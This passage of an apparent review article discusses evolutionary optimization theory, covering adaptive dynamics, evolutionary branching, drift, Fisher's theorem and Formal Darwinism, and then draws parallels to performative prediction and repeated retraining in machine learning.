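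*Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection* (2010) traces this line of theory to 1984 work by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman, who aimed to close the gap between genetic models and models of traits. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman (1997) assign the two kinds of model to different time scales. Most population genetics describes short-term evolution, while the ESS applies to long-term evolution, in which new mutations keep arriving.

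The argument depends on the right mutations being available. Gyllenberg and colleagues say biologists do not yet know enough about how genes produce traits to predict when they will be. They also note that the mathematical results cover only constant environments and organisms that are all born in the same state. Even in those cases, they say, it is not fully clear whether evolution always reaches the ESS.

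When the population already contains several alleles, a new one appears in several kinds of heterozygote, and its growth depends on their average number of offspring. In the example, a new allele whose carriers have 5.8 offspring when paired with A and 5.5 when paired with a would grow by a factor of 1.07, although neither heterozygote has as many offspring as Aa.

Small mutations avoid most of these difficulties. Their effects roughly add up, so the heterozygote lies about halfway between the two homozygotes. Its ψ usually falls between theirs too, and the allele whose homozygote has the higher ψ takes over. Metz and Geritz point out that this reasoning fails close to a peak of ψ. In the earlier birth-rate model, where the best rate is 2.30, suppose that residents have a rate of 2.25 and each copy of a mutant allele adds 0.06. The heterozygote, at 2.31, is closer to the peak than either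 homozygote, so both alleles persist. The population then contains birth rates of 2.25, 2.31 and 2.37 instead of a single value. Metz and Geritz think this makes little practical difference, since real populations are always scattered around a predicted ESS.

### Random mating can prevent branching

Sex is a more serious problem for branching. In the earlier model of birds competing for seeds, two clonal types with trait values of −0.2 and 0.2 move apart because birds with values in between do slightly worse. If the two types instead mate at random and many genes of small effect determine beak size, half of all matings are between the types, and their young cluster around 0. Birds at 0 have a growth rate of −0.014, so selection against them is far too weak to remove so many, and the population stays in one group even though selection favours the extremes.

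Assortative mating, in which individuals prefer mates like themselves, can make a split possible again because fewer young come from mixed pairs. In 1999, Ulf Dieckmann and Michael Doebeli simulated sexual populations in which genes for mating preference could evolve alongside genes for an ecological trait. With random mating, the populations stayed at the branching point. When preferences could evolve, selection favoured females who chose similar mates, because they had fewer intermediate young, and the population split in two. The population could also split when females chose mates by a marker with no ecological effect. Chance first had to link the marker to the ecological trait, and selection could then strengthen that link.

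Critics, including Sergey Gavrilets, objected that these simulations made splitting too easy, partly because being choosy never reduced a female's chance of mating. The bird model gives a rough idea of how much this matters, if one unit of time is a generation. Avoiding the other type keeps half of a female's young from being intermediate. With types at −0.2 and 0.2, the benefit is about 0.7%, so a 1% risk of finding no mate would cancel it. When only the two types are present, the disadvantage of intermediate birds never exceeds about 7.5%, so the benefit of choosiness is always less than 4%.

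A branching point in a clonal model therefore shows where competition favours the extremes. Whether a sexual population splits there depends on how its members choose mates and how much being choosy reduces their fitness. Other responses are possible, such as differences between males and females or a lasting mixture of alleles.

### Large steps

An optimization principle ψ ranks clonal types however much they differ, but the size of mutations can still affect where evolution stops. Suppose ψ is 1.0 at trait value 1, 0.6 at 2 and 1.3 at 3. Evolution by small steps stays at the lower peak at 1, because every step towards 2 reduces ψ. A single mutation from 1 to 3 skips the low values in between, and no later mutant at 1 can reverse the change. Metz and Geritz state the general result that small steps lead to a local maximum of ψ, while steps of unrestricted size lead to the global maximum.

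Without an optimization principle, a large mutation may add a type instead of replacing one. The next example changes the bird model by setting the width of competition to 2 and adding a second food supply for birds with a trait value of 3. All residents have a trait value of 0.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of birds the habitat supports, relative to 0 | 100% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
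| Competition from each resident, relative to its own type | 100% | 88% | 61% | 32% |
| Mutant's invasion fitness | 0 | −0.26 | −0.52 | **+0.35** |

With only small mutations, the population would stay at 0 indefinitely. A mutant at 3 can invade, and birds at 0 can invade a population at 3, so the two types coexist. Testing only mutants similar to the residents would therefore give the wrong final number of types.

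*The transition from evolutionary stability to branching* describes a related effect near a trait value that resists similar mutants. Some pairs of types that start near this value evolve back to it, with one type dying out on the way, while others evolve away from it, usually towards a distant outcome. As a model's parameters approach the point at which branching begins, pairs that evolve away occur closer to the resistant value, so a smaller mutation can create one. *Evolutionary branching in a stochastic population model with discrete mutational steps* (2013) also finds that small but realistic mutational steps produce a different pattern of branching than infinitely small steps do.

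### When chance outweighs selection

In a finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck alone. The resulting random change in the frequencies of types is called *genetic drift*. A mutation becomes *fixed* when every member of the population carries it. If one mutant appears in a population of N clones, and s is the difference between the logarithms of mutant and resident fitness, Motoo Kimura's formula, in the form used in *Influence of mutation bias and hydrophobicity on the substitution rates*, gives the probability of fixation as

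(1 − e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−Ns)).

| Effect of mutation | Fixation probability, N = 100 | Fixation probability, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% advantage (s = 0.01) | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| None (s = 0) | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| About 1% disadvantage (s = −0.01) | 0.6% | 0.00005% |

Even the advantageous mutation nearly always disappears. In the smaller population, the harmful mutation is more than half as likely to become fixed as the neutral one, so evolution often lowers ψ. In the larger population, a harmful mutation of this size almost never becomes fixed. Selection usually outweighs drift when N times s is well above 1.

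Drift can also change the direction of selection. Claessen et al. describe models in which finite local populations evolve to disperse more than deterministic theory predicts. Neighbours in a small population are often relatives, so an individual that leaves reduces the competition they face. Local population sizes also vary randomly, so a disperser always has some chance of finding a less crowded place. Proulx and Day warn more generally that a type's long-run growth rate in a fluctuating environment may not fully describe evolution in a finite population, because it reduces a random process to one certain outcome.

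### Maximizing fitness and entropy together

A finite population still maximizes a quantity when each genotype has a fixed fitness f, mutations are rare enough for the population to consist of one genotype at a time, and mutation between any two genotypes is equally likely in either direction. Sella and Hirsh (2005) found this quantity through an exact analogy with thermodynamics in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*.

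Kimura's formula implies that a mutation with effect s is e^((N−1)s) times as likely to become fixed as the reverse mutation. Over a long time, the population therefore spends e^((N−1)s) times as long with the better genotype as with the worse one. For any number of genotypes, the share of time spent with each is proportional to

e^((N−1) ln f).

Physicists use the same formula for the energy states of a system at a given temperature. Log fitness corresponds to minus the energy, and population size to the inverse of temperature. A small population, like a hot system, often occupies unfavourable states.

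The number of genotypes that produce a trait also affects how often a population has it. Suppose one genotype gives a good trait and five others give a trait with about 1% lower fitness. With N = 100, the good genotype has a weight of e^0.99, or about 2.7, against 1 for each of the others, so the population has the good trait 2.7/7.7, or 35%, of the time. With N = 1,000, it has the good trait more than 99.9% of the time.

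The process maximizes *free fitness*, which is average log fitness plus entropy divided by N − 1. The average is weighted by the probability of finding the population with each genotype, and entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. With N = 100, and log fitness measured from the poorer trait, free fitness is 0.010 if the population is certain to have the best genotype and 0.020 if all six are equally likely. It is highest, at 0.021, when the probabilities match the formula. *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Barton and Coe, 2009) uses the analogy to justify an approximation for the evolution of traits that vary continuously.

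One requirement is that mutations be very rare. In *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence*, the product of population size, mutation rate per site and number of sites must be far below 1. With a thousand sites and a mutation rate of one in a billion per site, the population would have to be much smaller than a million.

The result also requires more than an optimization principle, because fixation depends on the strength of selection as well as its direction. In the earlier crowding model, a hardy mutant multiplies by 1.33 a year among fast residents, while a fast mutant multiplies by 0.56 among hardy ones. With fixed fitnesses, their log growth rates would be equal and opposite, but here they are 0.29 and −0.58. ψ ranks the two types correctly but does not determine how much time a small population would spend with each. In a rock-scissors-paper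 cycle, no such ranking exists, and the population tends to keep moving around the cycle.

### Branching in small populations

In *Evolutionary Branching in a Finite Population*, Wakano and Iwasa (2013) simulated a game in which individuals invest in a benefit that they share with a partner. In a very large population, investment evolves to an intermediate level, the branching point, and then the population splits into high and low investors. With 8,000 individuals, the simulated population split as soon as it reached the branching point. With 1,000, it stayed there for a time that varied widely between runs before splitting, and with 200 it did not split.

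To explain this, they followed the variance V of the trait, which measures how widely individuals differ. At the branching point, the average change in V each generation is

[(N − 1)/N]·w·V² − V/N + [(N − 1)/N]·μσ²,

where w is the strength of selection for extremes, μ the mutation rate and σ² the variance of mutation sizes. Selection widens the spread, drift narrows it, and mutation supplies new variation. The variance grows without limit, which Wakano and Iwasa treat as branching, if

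4μσ²(N − 1)²w > 1.

In their simulations μ was 0.01, σ was 0.02 and w was about 0.1, which gives a threshold of about 790 individuals (calculated here). In a population of 1,000, just above the threshold, the average tendency towards a wider spread is much weaker than the random changes in V, so chance largely determines the waiting time. In a population of 200, V settles near 0.0008, and chance would have to raise it about sixtyfold before selection could split the population. Because the condition contains the square of population size, halving a large population means that selection for extremes must be about four times as strong.

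*Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* later simulated a similar game and found that chance also affects what happens after a split. Populations of 200 that started out identical had three kinds of outcome, only one of which was a lasting split into two groups. A single population that fails to branch is therefore weak evidence against the theory, and testing the theory would require many replicate populations of different sizes.

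### The dispute of 2005

In 2005, the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* published a debate about the assumptions of adaptive dynamics, beginning with *20 Questions on Adaptive Dynamics*, a review by David Waxman and Sergey Gavrilets. They accepted that the theory offers useful approximations for studying selection that depends on population density or on how common each type is, but stressed that its conclusions hold only within limits. Their main concerns included how the theory treats inheritance and mutation, and the inference from branching in clones to the origin of species.

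The limits matter most at a branching point, as the bird example shows. A mutant that differs by 0.1 from residents at 0 has an invasion fitness of about 0.004, but one that differs by 0.01 has an invasion fitness of about 0.00004. Smaller mutations make the mathematics more accurate, but they make selection so weak that only an enormous population could respond to it reliably.

The journal published several replies. Doebeli and Dieckmann defended adaptive dynamics as a tool for studying the ecology of speciation. On this view, a branching point identifies the ecological conditions that favour a split, and a separate genetic model is needed to show whether reproductive isolation can evolve. Géza Meszéna argued from continuity that types differing only slightly must compete in similar ways, which makes their dynamics simple. Metz and Geritz later made the related point that if mutations are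 small and fitness changes smoothly with the traits, the theory's assumptions of clonal inheritance and rare mutations can be relaxed "quite a bit".

The critics' case is strongest on speciation, where random mating can prevent a population from splitting. It is weaker on gradual change away from branching points, where other methods support the theory. Lion, Sasaki and Boots (2023), in *Extending eco-evolutionary theory with oligomorphic dynamics*, note that quantitative genetics, which starts from existing variation, makes similar long-term predictions when the range of trait values is narrow.

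### Populations that already vary

Adaptive dynamics assumes that the population settles before each new mutant arrives, so it cannot describe evolution while population sizes are still changing. Quantitative genetics can, but its ecological models usually assume that the trait's distribution has a single peak of constant width, which rules out branching. Lion and colleagues favour *oligomorphic* ("few forms") *dynamics*, a method that Akira Sasaki and Ulf Dieckmann introduced in 2011. It treats a population as a small number of clusters and tracks each cluster's size, average trait and trait variance as the environment changes.

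For a narrow, bell-shaped cluster, the average trait changes at a rate equal to the variance V times the selection gradient. At a branching point, the variance grows at rate wV² plus new variation from mutation, as in Wakano and Iwasa's equation without drift. The speed of branching therefore depends strongly on existing variation. In the bird model, w is 3/4 at the branching point, so without new mutations a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1 would spread apart in about 130 units of time, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 would take about 13,000. The approximation fails once the cluster is wide.

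Existing variation can also affect the direction of a split. In *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification*, simulated individuals contribute to two interchangeable public goods, so adaptive dynamics predicts that a split is equally likely in any direction. The simulated populations instead tended to split at right angles to the direction from which they had approached the branching point. This may be because selection during the approach had left less variation in that direction than at right angles to it.

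An optimization principle does not predict such short-term changes either. Suppose equal numbers of the hardy and fast types colonize an empty habitat. In the first year the fast type multiplies by 9 and the hardy type by 4, so the fast type makes up 69% of the population. Its share keeps rising until crowding reduces f below 4/9, when the hardy type begins to replace it. The population's average (ln a)/b therefore falls at first, although evolution eventually maximizes it.

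Lion and colleagues present oligomorphic dynamics for clonal populations, and they note that most ecological models in quantitative genetics also leave out the effects of sexual reproduction on population dynamics. To predict whether a sexual population will split, one still has to model its genes and its mating.

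## Why optimization models often work anyway

Biologists who study foraging, clutch size or sex ratios choose a quantity that organisms seem likely to maximize, such as energy intake, calculate the best feasible behaviour and compare it with what animals do. They seldom ask whether an optimization principle exists, yet the predicted and observed behaviour often match well. Gyllenberg and colleagues call this a paradox, because the method leaves out the feedback that determines where evolution ends.

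Their explanation is that an established ESS, by definition, has the highest invasion fitness of any feasible type in the environment it creates. A biologist who measures that environment can therefore find the trait by maximizing fitness there, without knowing how the environment arose. Gyllenberg and colleagues judge the optimization literature "not so much wrong as imprecise", because biologists have mostly tested it on predictions of this limited kind.

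Even these predictions assume that the population is at an ESS and that the chosen quantity is a fair substitute for fitness. A higher energy intake may not help a forager that has to feed among predators to get it.

### Mating times in dung flies

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Parker used this method to predict how long male yellow dung flies mate. Females lay their eggs on fresh cow pats, where males search for mates. A male displaces sperm from earlier males, so he fertilizes more eggs the longer he mates, but each extra minute adds fewer than the one before. After mating, he guards the female while she lays, and then searches for another.

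A male dung fly does best to stop mating when another minute would fertilize fewer eggs than his average per minute over the whole cycle of searching, mating and guarding. Geoff Parker estimated that searching and guarding took about 156 minutes, and measured how many more eggs a male fertilized by mating for longer. From these he predicted a mating time of 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36. Parker and Leigh Simmons later found that larger males, which displace sperm faster, mate for less time, as the same reasoning predicts.

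Parker measured the search time instead of trying to predict it. Search time depends partly on how many other males are searching, which in turn depends on how long those males spend mating. The calculation shows which mating time suits the flies' circumstances, but doesn't explain those circumstances.

### A fishery that changes the environment

This limitation matters when people disturb a population. In the earlier model of age at maturity, the best age is 1 + 1/(juvenile death rate), so a biologist can predict it by measuring only that rate.

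Suppose a fishery starts to catch fish on their spawning grounds, which adds 0.25 to the adult death rate and doesn't affect juveniles. The table compares three fish stocks that differ only in how crowding limits them. The numbers are illustrative calculations from the same model, in which the adult and juvenile death rates without crowding are both 0.25 before fishing.

| Crowding affects | Juvenile death rate before fishing | Age at maturity before fishing | Juvenile death rate at the new ESS | Age at maturity at the new ESS |
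|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| Deaths at all ages | 0.48 | 3.1 | 0.39 | 3.6 |
| Juvenile deaths | 0.72 | 2.4 | 0.46 | 3.2 |

Before fishing, the formula gives the right age at maturity for all three stocks. A biologist who kept using the old juvenile death rates would predict that fishing has no effect on that age, because the fishery catches no juveniles. That prediction is correct only for the stock in which crowding affects births. In the other two, fishing reduces crowding, so more juveniles survive and selection favors later maturity.

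Measuring the death rate again improves the prediction but doesn't make it exact. Where crowding kills juveniles, their death rate first falls to 0.43, before the fish have evolved, and the formula then predicts maturity at 3.3. But as maturity evolves upward, crowding increases again, and evolution stops at 3.2. Predicting 3.2 in advance requires knowing where crowding acts and doing the full ESS calculation. Gyllenberg and colleagues conclude that maximizing in a measured environment is "of little practical use" for judging the effects of fishing rules or global warming.

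### Three claims about what evolution improves

The statement that evolution maximizes fitness can mean at least three things:

- Individuals look well designed for their present environment.
- An optimization principle exists, so evolution maximizes one fixed function of the traits whichever types are feasible.
- The population does better over time.

Dieckmann and Ferrière make a related distinction between particular and universal optimization. An ESS usually maximizes success only in its own environment, so modelers can't find it by maximizing success in an arbitrarily chosen one.

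A model of dispersal shows that individuals can be well designed even when no optimization principle exists and the population does no better. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes a species whose offspring either stay where they were born or risk death to reach another site. In the simplest case, each site supports one adult, which produces many clonal offspring and then dies. Suppose half of the offspring that leave die on the way. The table shows the expected number of sites that a mutant parent's offspring win, which we calculated from the model. A mutant spreads if this number is above 1.

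| Share of mutant's offspring that leave | Residents send out 1/2 | Residents send out 2/3 | Residents send out 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| 2/3 | 1.016 | 1 | 1.010 |
| 4/5 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 1 |

The ESS is to send out two thirds of the offspring. When the other parents do this, no parent can do better by sending out a different fraction. If it kept more offspring at home, more siblings would compete for a single site, and if it sent out more, too many would die on the way.

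Yet the model has no optimization principle. The share of offspring that each successful mutant sends out is closer to 2/3 than the residents' share, so closeness to 2/3 rises with each replacement. But maximizing closeness does not predict the outcome under every constraint. If only 1/2 and 4/5 are feasible, it would predict 4/5, which is slightly closer, but neither type can invade the other, so whichever is established first stays. Evolving to the ESS doesn't benefit the population either. If the population began with no dispersal, every site would already be full, so the number of adults is the same at the ESS, but a third of all offspring die on the way to another site.

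Parker's results likewise support only the claim about individual design, not the claim that the flies' evolution followed an optimization principle. Longer mating also does not produce more flies, because a male that displaces a rival's sperm gains only the offspring that the rival loses.

Okasha and Paternotte (2014) add in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that a population can have the highest possible mean fitness while some of its members would be better off in a different equilibrium. Good design for individuals is therefore independent of good results for the population, and each needs its own evidence.

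### Fisher's theorem and the part of the change it describes

Defenders of maximization often start with Fisher's fundamental theorem, which states that mean fitness increases at a rate equal to the *additive genetic variance* in fitness. This is the variance among individuals in the sum of their alleles' average effects. An allele's average effect is roughly how much an individual's fitness would change, on average, if it had one more copy of that allele.

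Mean fitness can fall, although the theorem seems to rule this out because a variance cannot be negative. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (Birch, 2015) cites a 1964 model by the geneticist Patrick Moran in which selection on two genes lowers mean fitness. Fisher himself constructed an example in 1941.

George Price resolved the apparent contradiction in 1972 by reading Fisher's fundamental theorem as covering only the change in mean fitness that would follow from new gene frequencies if the average effects stayed the same. Warren Ewens later brought this reading into mainstream population genetics.

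An invented clonal example shows the difference. Helpers benefit everyone but leave fewer offspring than cheats, who don't help. When a fraction p of the population are cheats, a helper leaves 3 − 2p offspring and a cheat leaves 4 − 2p.

| | Now | Next generation, with the old offspring numbers | Next generation, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cheats | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Offspring per helper | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
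| Offspring per cheat | 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With separate generations, the theorem gives the partial change as the additive variance divided by mean fitness. That is 0.25/2.5, or 0.1, which matches the rise from 2.5 to 2.6. But mean fitness actually falls by 0.1, because everyone gets less help as cheats spread.

Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, defends the partial change as the right measure of what natural selection contributes. Fisher knew that other forces act at the same time. Ten pages after stating the theorem, he gave the total rate of change in mean fitness M as

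W − D − M/C,

where W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C represents crowding, with C a constant.

Grafen develops this into a model in which the best trait value keeps moving and the population follows it at a constant distance. Selection raises mean fitness exactly as fast as the moving optimum lowers it, so mean fitness stays at zero. His model also includes a contribution from selection against extreme types, which Fisher's formula lacks, so he concludes that the theorem covers only selection that pushes a trait in one direction.

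Birch accepts the mathematics but denies that the partial change is the whole effect of natural selection. In the example, selection increased the share of cheats, which caused the loss of help. Counting the gain of 0.1 as selection's effect and the loss of 0.2 as an environmental effect separates two results of one process.

Samir Okasha suggests reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the rest of the population's genes. Birch replies that selection often cannot act without changing that environment, so the restated principle is empty in the very cases that caused the difficulty. Grafen answers sceptics in general that they offer no better way to isolate selection's contribution. Even if he is right, the total change determines where evolution goes, so the theorem does not provide an optimization principle.

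### Formal Darwinism

Grafen's other argument does not use mean fitness. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) calls examples of falling mean fitness "not relevant" to what most biologists mean by optimization. Those biologists ask which phenotype would be best for an individual, such as the best wing length, whereas mean fitness is a property of a population and depends on its gene frequencies.

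His Formal Darwinism project connects the Price equation to *optimization programmes*. According to the Price equation in its simplest form, the change in an allele's frequency equals the covariance between carrying the allele and relative number of offspring. In the example of helpers and cheats, the relative number of offspring is 0.8 for helpers and 1.2 for cheats, so the covariance is 0.1 and the share of cheats rises from 50% to 60%. An optimization programme specifies a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximize.

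Grafen proves that if every individual has the best feasible phenotype, no allele is expected to change in frequency and no feasible alternative would spread. The converse also holds. If all individuals fall equally short of the best, allele frequencies are not expected to change, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in fitness, each allele's frequency changes according to its covariance with fitness.

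In 2006 he extended these results to social behaviour by replacing an individual's own offspring with its *inclusive fitness*. Inclusive fitness is an action's effect on the individual's own offspring plus its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, so an action that leaves an individual with one fewer offspring and its full siblings with three more in total increases inclusive fitness by half an offspring.

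Wild and West defend this idea as an "incredibly useful approximation". They require that individuals control the quantity they appear to maximize and that selection favour genes that increase it. They reject a rival measure, "folk inclusive fitness", partly because it counts some offspring twice. Suppose an individual gives up two offspring to help its full siblings have three more. Helping increases the rival measure because 3 is greater than 2, but selection acts against helping because the siblings' offspring count half as much, and half of 3 is less than 2.

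The dispersal model shows what kind of maximization they have in mind. If z is the share of offspring that usually leave, μ the risk of death on the way and r the relatedness between offspring born at the same site, leaving raises inclusive fitness when

r(1 − z)/(1 − μz) > μ.

With r = 1 and μ = 0.5, leaving is better than staying when z is 1/2, worse when z is 4/5, and equally good when z is 2/3. Wild and West treat the population's average behaviour as fixed, which is reasonable for one individual's decision. But that average changes as the population evolves, and the best decision changes with it.

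### Birch's four kinds of maximization

Birch sorts maximization claims by whose fitness they concern and by whether they describe the end of evolution or its direction.

| | At a stable equilibrium | Before equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | It is as high as possible | Selection raises it |
| Individual fitness | Every individual has the best feasible phenotype | Selection moves the population towards that state |

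Fisher's theorem cannot establish either claim about mean fitness, because it doesn't determine where the total change stops and it leaves out some of selection's effects along the way. The quantity maximized under an optimization principle is different again, because it can keep rising while the population's long-run growth rate returns to zero after each replacement.

Formal Darwinism concerns individual fitness, but Birch argues that it does not link the best phenotypes to stable equilibria. His examples involve an allele whose heterozygotes do best, as with the sickle-cell allele. Allele frequencies can then stay constant even though many individuals have inferior phenotypes. Even then, Grafen's condition for no "scope for selection" is not met, because he includes hypothetical genes as well as those present.

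The reverse can happen too. In the earlier example, AA, Aa and aa individuals have 5, 6 and 4 offspring in uncrowded conditions. If everyone were Aa, everyone would have the best phenotype. After one round of random mating, half the young would be homozygotes, and the average number of offspring would fall from 6 to 5.25.

Grafen's results also do not show that selection moves a population towards the best phenotypes. In a rock-scissors-paper cycle, the successful type has higher fitness at every step, as the Price equation requires, but the population only cycles through the same types. Sarkar argues more generally in *Formal Darwinism* that when fitness depends on how common each type is, evolution probably does not maximize anything closely related to fitness.

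One reply is to treat the mix of types in the population as part of the environment. Individuals can then be optimal given what the others are doing, although Birch notes that the best strategy now may not be the best a generation later. This keeps the claim about individual design but does not predict the direction of evolution. The simple 2008 model has no density dependence, so it leaves out the feedback loop that determines which environment arises.

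Grafen regards cases like the sickle-cell allele as exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows this, since his results would hold even if such cases were common. The success of optimization research may show that they are rare, but then that success, not Grafen's proofs, would justify the research. Okasha and Paternotte still think the results are useful as conditions that any definition of fitness should satisfy.

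In his response to commentaries on *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), Grafen admitted that he had oversold the project in some respects. Birch had questioned in his commentary whether an optimization programme is the right way to represent design, and Grafen left the question open.

Birch proposes reasoning backwards from cases where organisms are clearly well designed. If selection maximizes individual fitness only under special conditions, a close match between an animal and a calculated optimum suggests that something like those conditions held in its past. The environment must have stayed similar for long enough, and the animal's genes must have allowed the trait to evolve.

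Biologists can test such hypotheses separately. For example, if dung flies have adapted to how long males usually search for a mate, populations in which females have long been scarce should have evolved longer matings. Raising flies from several populations under the same conditions would show whether any difference is inherited or whether males adjust how long they mate to the females they meet.

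## Predictive models that change the data they are trained on

Predictions can change what they predict. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. When a traffic app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Developers of machine-learning systems, however, usually choose the model that makes the smallest errors on data they already have, and assume that future data will be similar. A biologist who measures an animal's environment and calculates the best trait for it likewise takes that environment as given.

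Social scientists call this effect *performativity*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast necessarily invalidates itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if the forecast were 0%, and each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the candidate's vote share by 0.2 points. A forecast of 50% then lowers the vote share by 10 points, to 50%, so the forecast is correct.

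### Stable and optimal models

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought this problem into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. A *loss* measures the error of a single prediction, and Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces.

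- The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on its own data, Risk(θ, D(θ)).
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that it produces.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

A developer checks stability by comparing different models on the same data. Checking optimality requires comparing each model on the data it would produce, and nobody can observe that data without deploying the model.

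In both Risk(θ, D(φ)) and invasion fitness, ρ(Y, E(X)), the first argument is a candidate and the second is the conditions set by the established model or type. A stable model is best on the data it creates, just as an ESS is best in the environment it creates. An ESS is also a kind of Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Similarly, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that a prediction is performatively stable exactly when it belongs to a Nash equilibrium of a game between two players, one who chooses the prediction and one who matches the outcome it causes.

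Performative risk, a model's loss on the data that results from its own deployment, varies from model to model, and developers care about it. It has no counterpart in the invasion fitness of a resident, because a resident's growth rate in its own environment is always zero.

### Repeated retraining

Developers often deal with changing data by retraining. They find the best model for the latest data, deploy it, collect new data and start again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a loop of two steps, optimization and then a shift in the data. The loop ends at a stable model, because retraining on the data collected after its deployment produces the same model.

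In a simple example, the model predicts the same number, θ, for every case. Deploying it produces data with a mean of 1 + εθ, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The mean of the data minimizes the average loss, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Predictions are partly self-fulfilling if ε is positive and partly self-negating if it is negative. The next table starts from θ = 0. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

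| ε | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Stable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | −5 |
| −1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.49 | 0.45 |

Retraining approaches the stable model in the first two rows and moves away from it in the last two. Perdomo and his co-authors found a general condition for convergence, which uses three quantities:

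- *Sensitivity*, ε, is the farthest that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The measure of distance is how far one would have to shift the data points, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Smoothness*, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least curvature that the loss has as the parameters change.

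Retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data they give rise to differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most εβ. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the retrained models differ by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two models closer together. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the original distance.

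When the loss is half the squared difference, β and γ are both 1, as *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms, so sensitivity has to be below 1. In the table's first row, sensitivity is 0.5, so the distance to the stable model halves each round.

The condition is a worst-case guarantee, and smaller steps can sometimes succeed where full retraining fails. With ε = −1.2, retraining overshoots further each time. If each round moves the model only halfway to the new mean, the model goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.455, approaching the stable value. Small mutations would have the same effect in evolution. With ε = 1.2, smaller steps do not help, because every step towards the new mean leads away from the stable model.

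Modern neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge without it, under different assumptions about how the data respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that one such approach measures the data's sensitivity to changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is reasonable when people react only to the predictions, since two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions.

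The basic theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use and whatever came before it. Adaptive dynamics similarly assumes that the population settles before the next mutant arrives. Later work on performative prediction lets the data respond gradually.

### When retraining makes performance worse

Retraining can converge to a bad model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct an example in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In its simplest form, every data point z equals εθ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining replaces θ with εθ, while performative risk is (1/2 − ε)θ². The table uses ε = 0.75, which is small enough for retraining to converge.

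| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Stable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model θ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Performative risk | −0.25 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0 |

In the first round, the old model has a loss of −0.25 on its own data and the new model has a loss of −0.28 on the same data, so switching to the new model looks like an improvement. But deploying the new model changes the data, and its loss rises to −0.14. This happens every round. Similarly, selection can reduce a population's size through a series of mutants that each do better than the residents.

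The loss in this example is unusual, but a gap can also arise with squared loss (half the squared error). In another example from the paper, the data always have mean μ, but their standard deviation is εθ, where θ is the prediction, so higher predictions make outcomes more variable. The stable model predicts μ, while the optimal one predicts μ/(1 + ε²). With μ = 10 and ε = 0.5, the stable model predicts 10 and has a performative risk of 12.5. The optimal model predicts 8, which is below the mean, but its performative risk is only 10 because the lower prediction makes the data less variable.

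Perdomo and his co-authors showed that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low, the loss is strongly convex and the loss does not change quickly with the data. Miller and colleagues point out that in many settings the loss changes too quickly for this guarantee to be useful.

Miller and colleagues also compared methods in a credit-scoring simulation from the 2020 article, running each method 50 times. In the simulation, a bank predicts defaults, and loan applicants change their reported features by an amount proportional to ε to get a better score. Two versions of retraining were designed to find a stable model, and two other methods were designed to minimize performative risk directly.

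| | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Less accurate than both direct methods | Little improvement after 10,000 samples |
| Direct method that first estimates how the data respond | Converged after a few thousand samples | Only slightly less accurate than at ε = 0.0001 |
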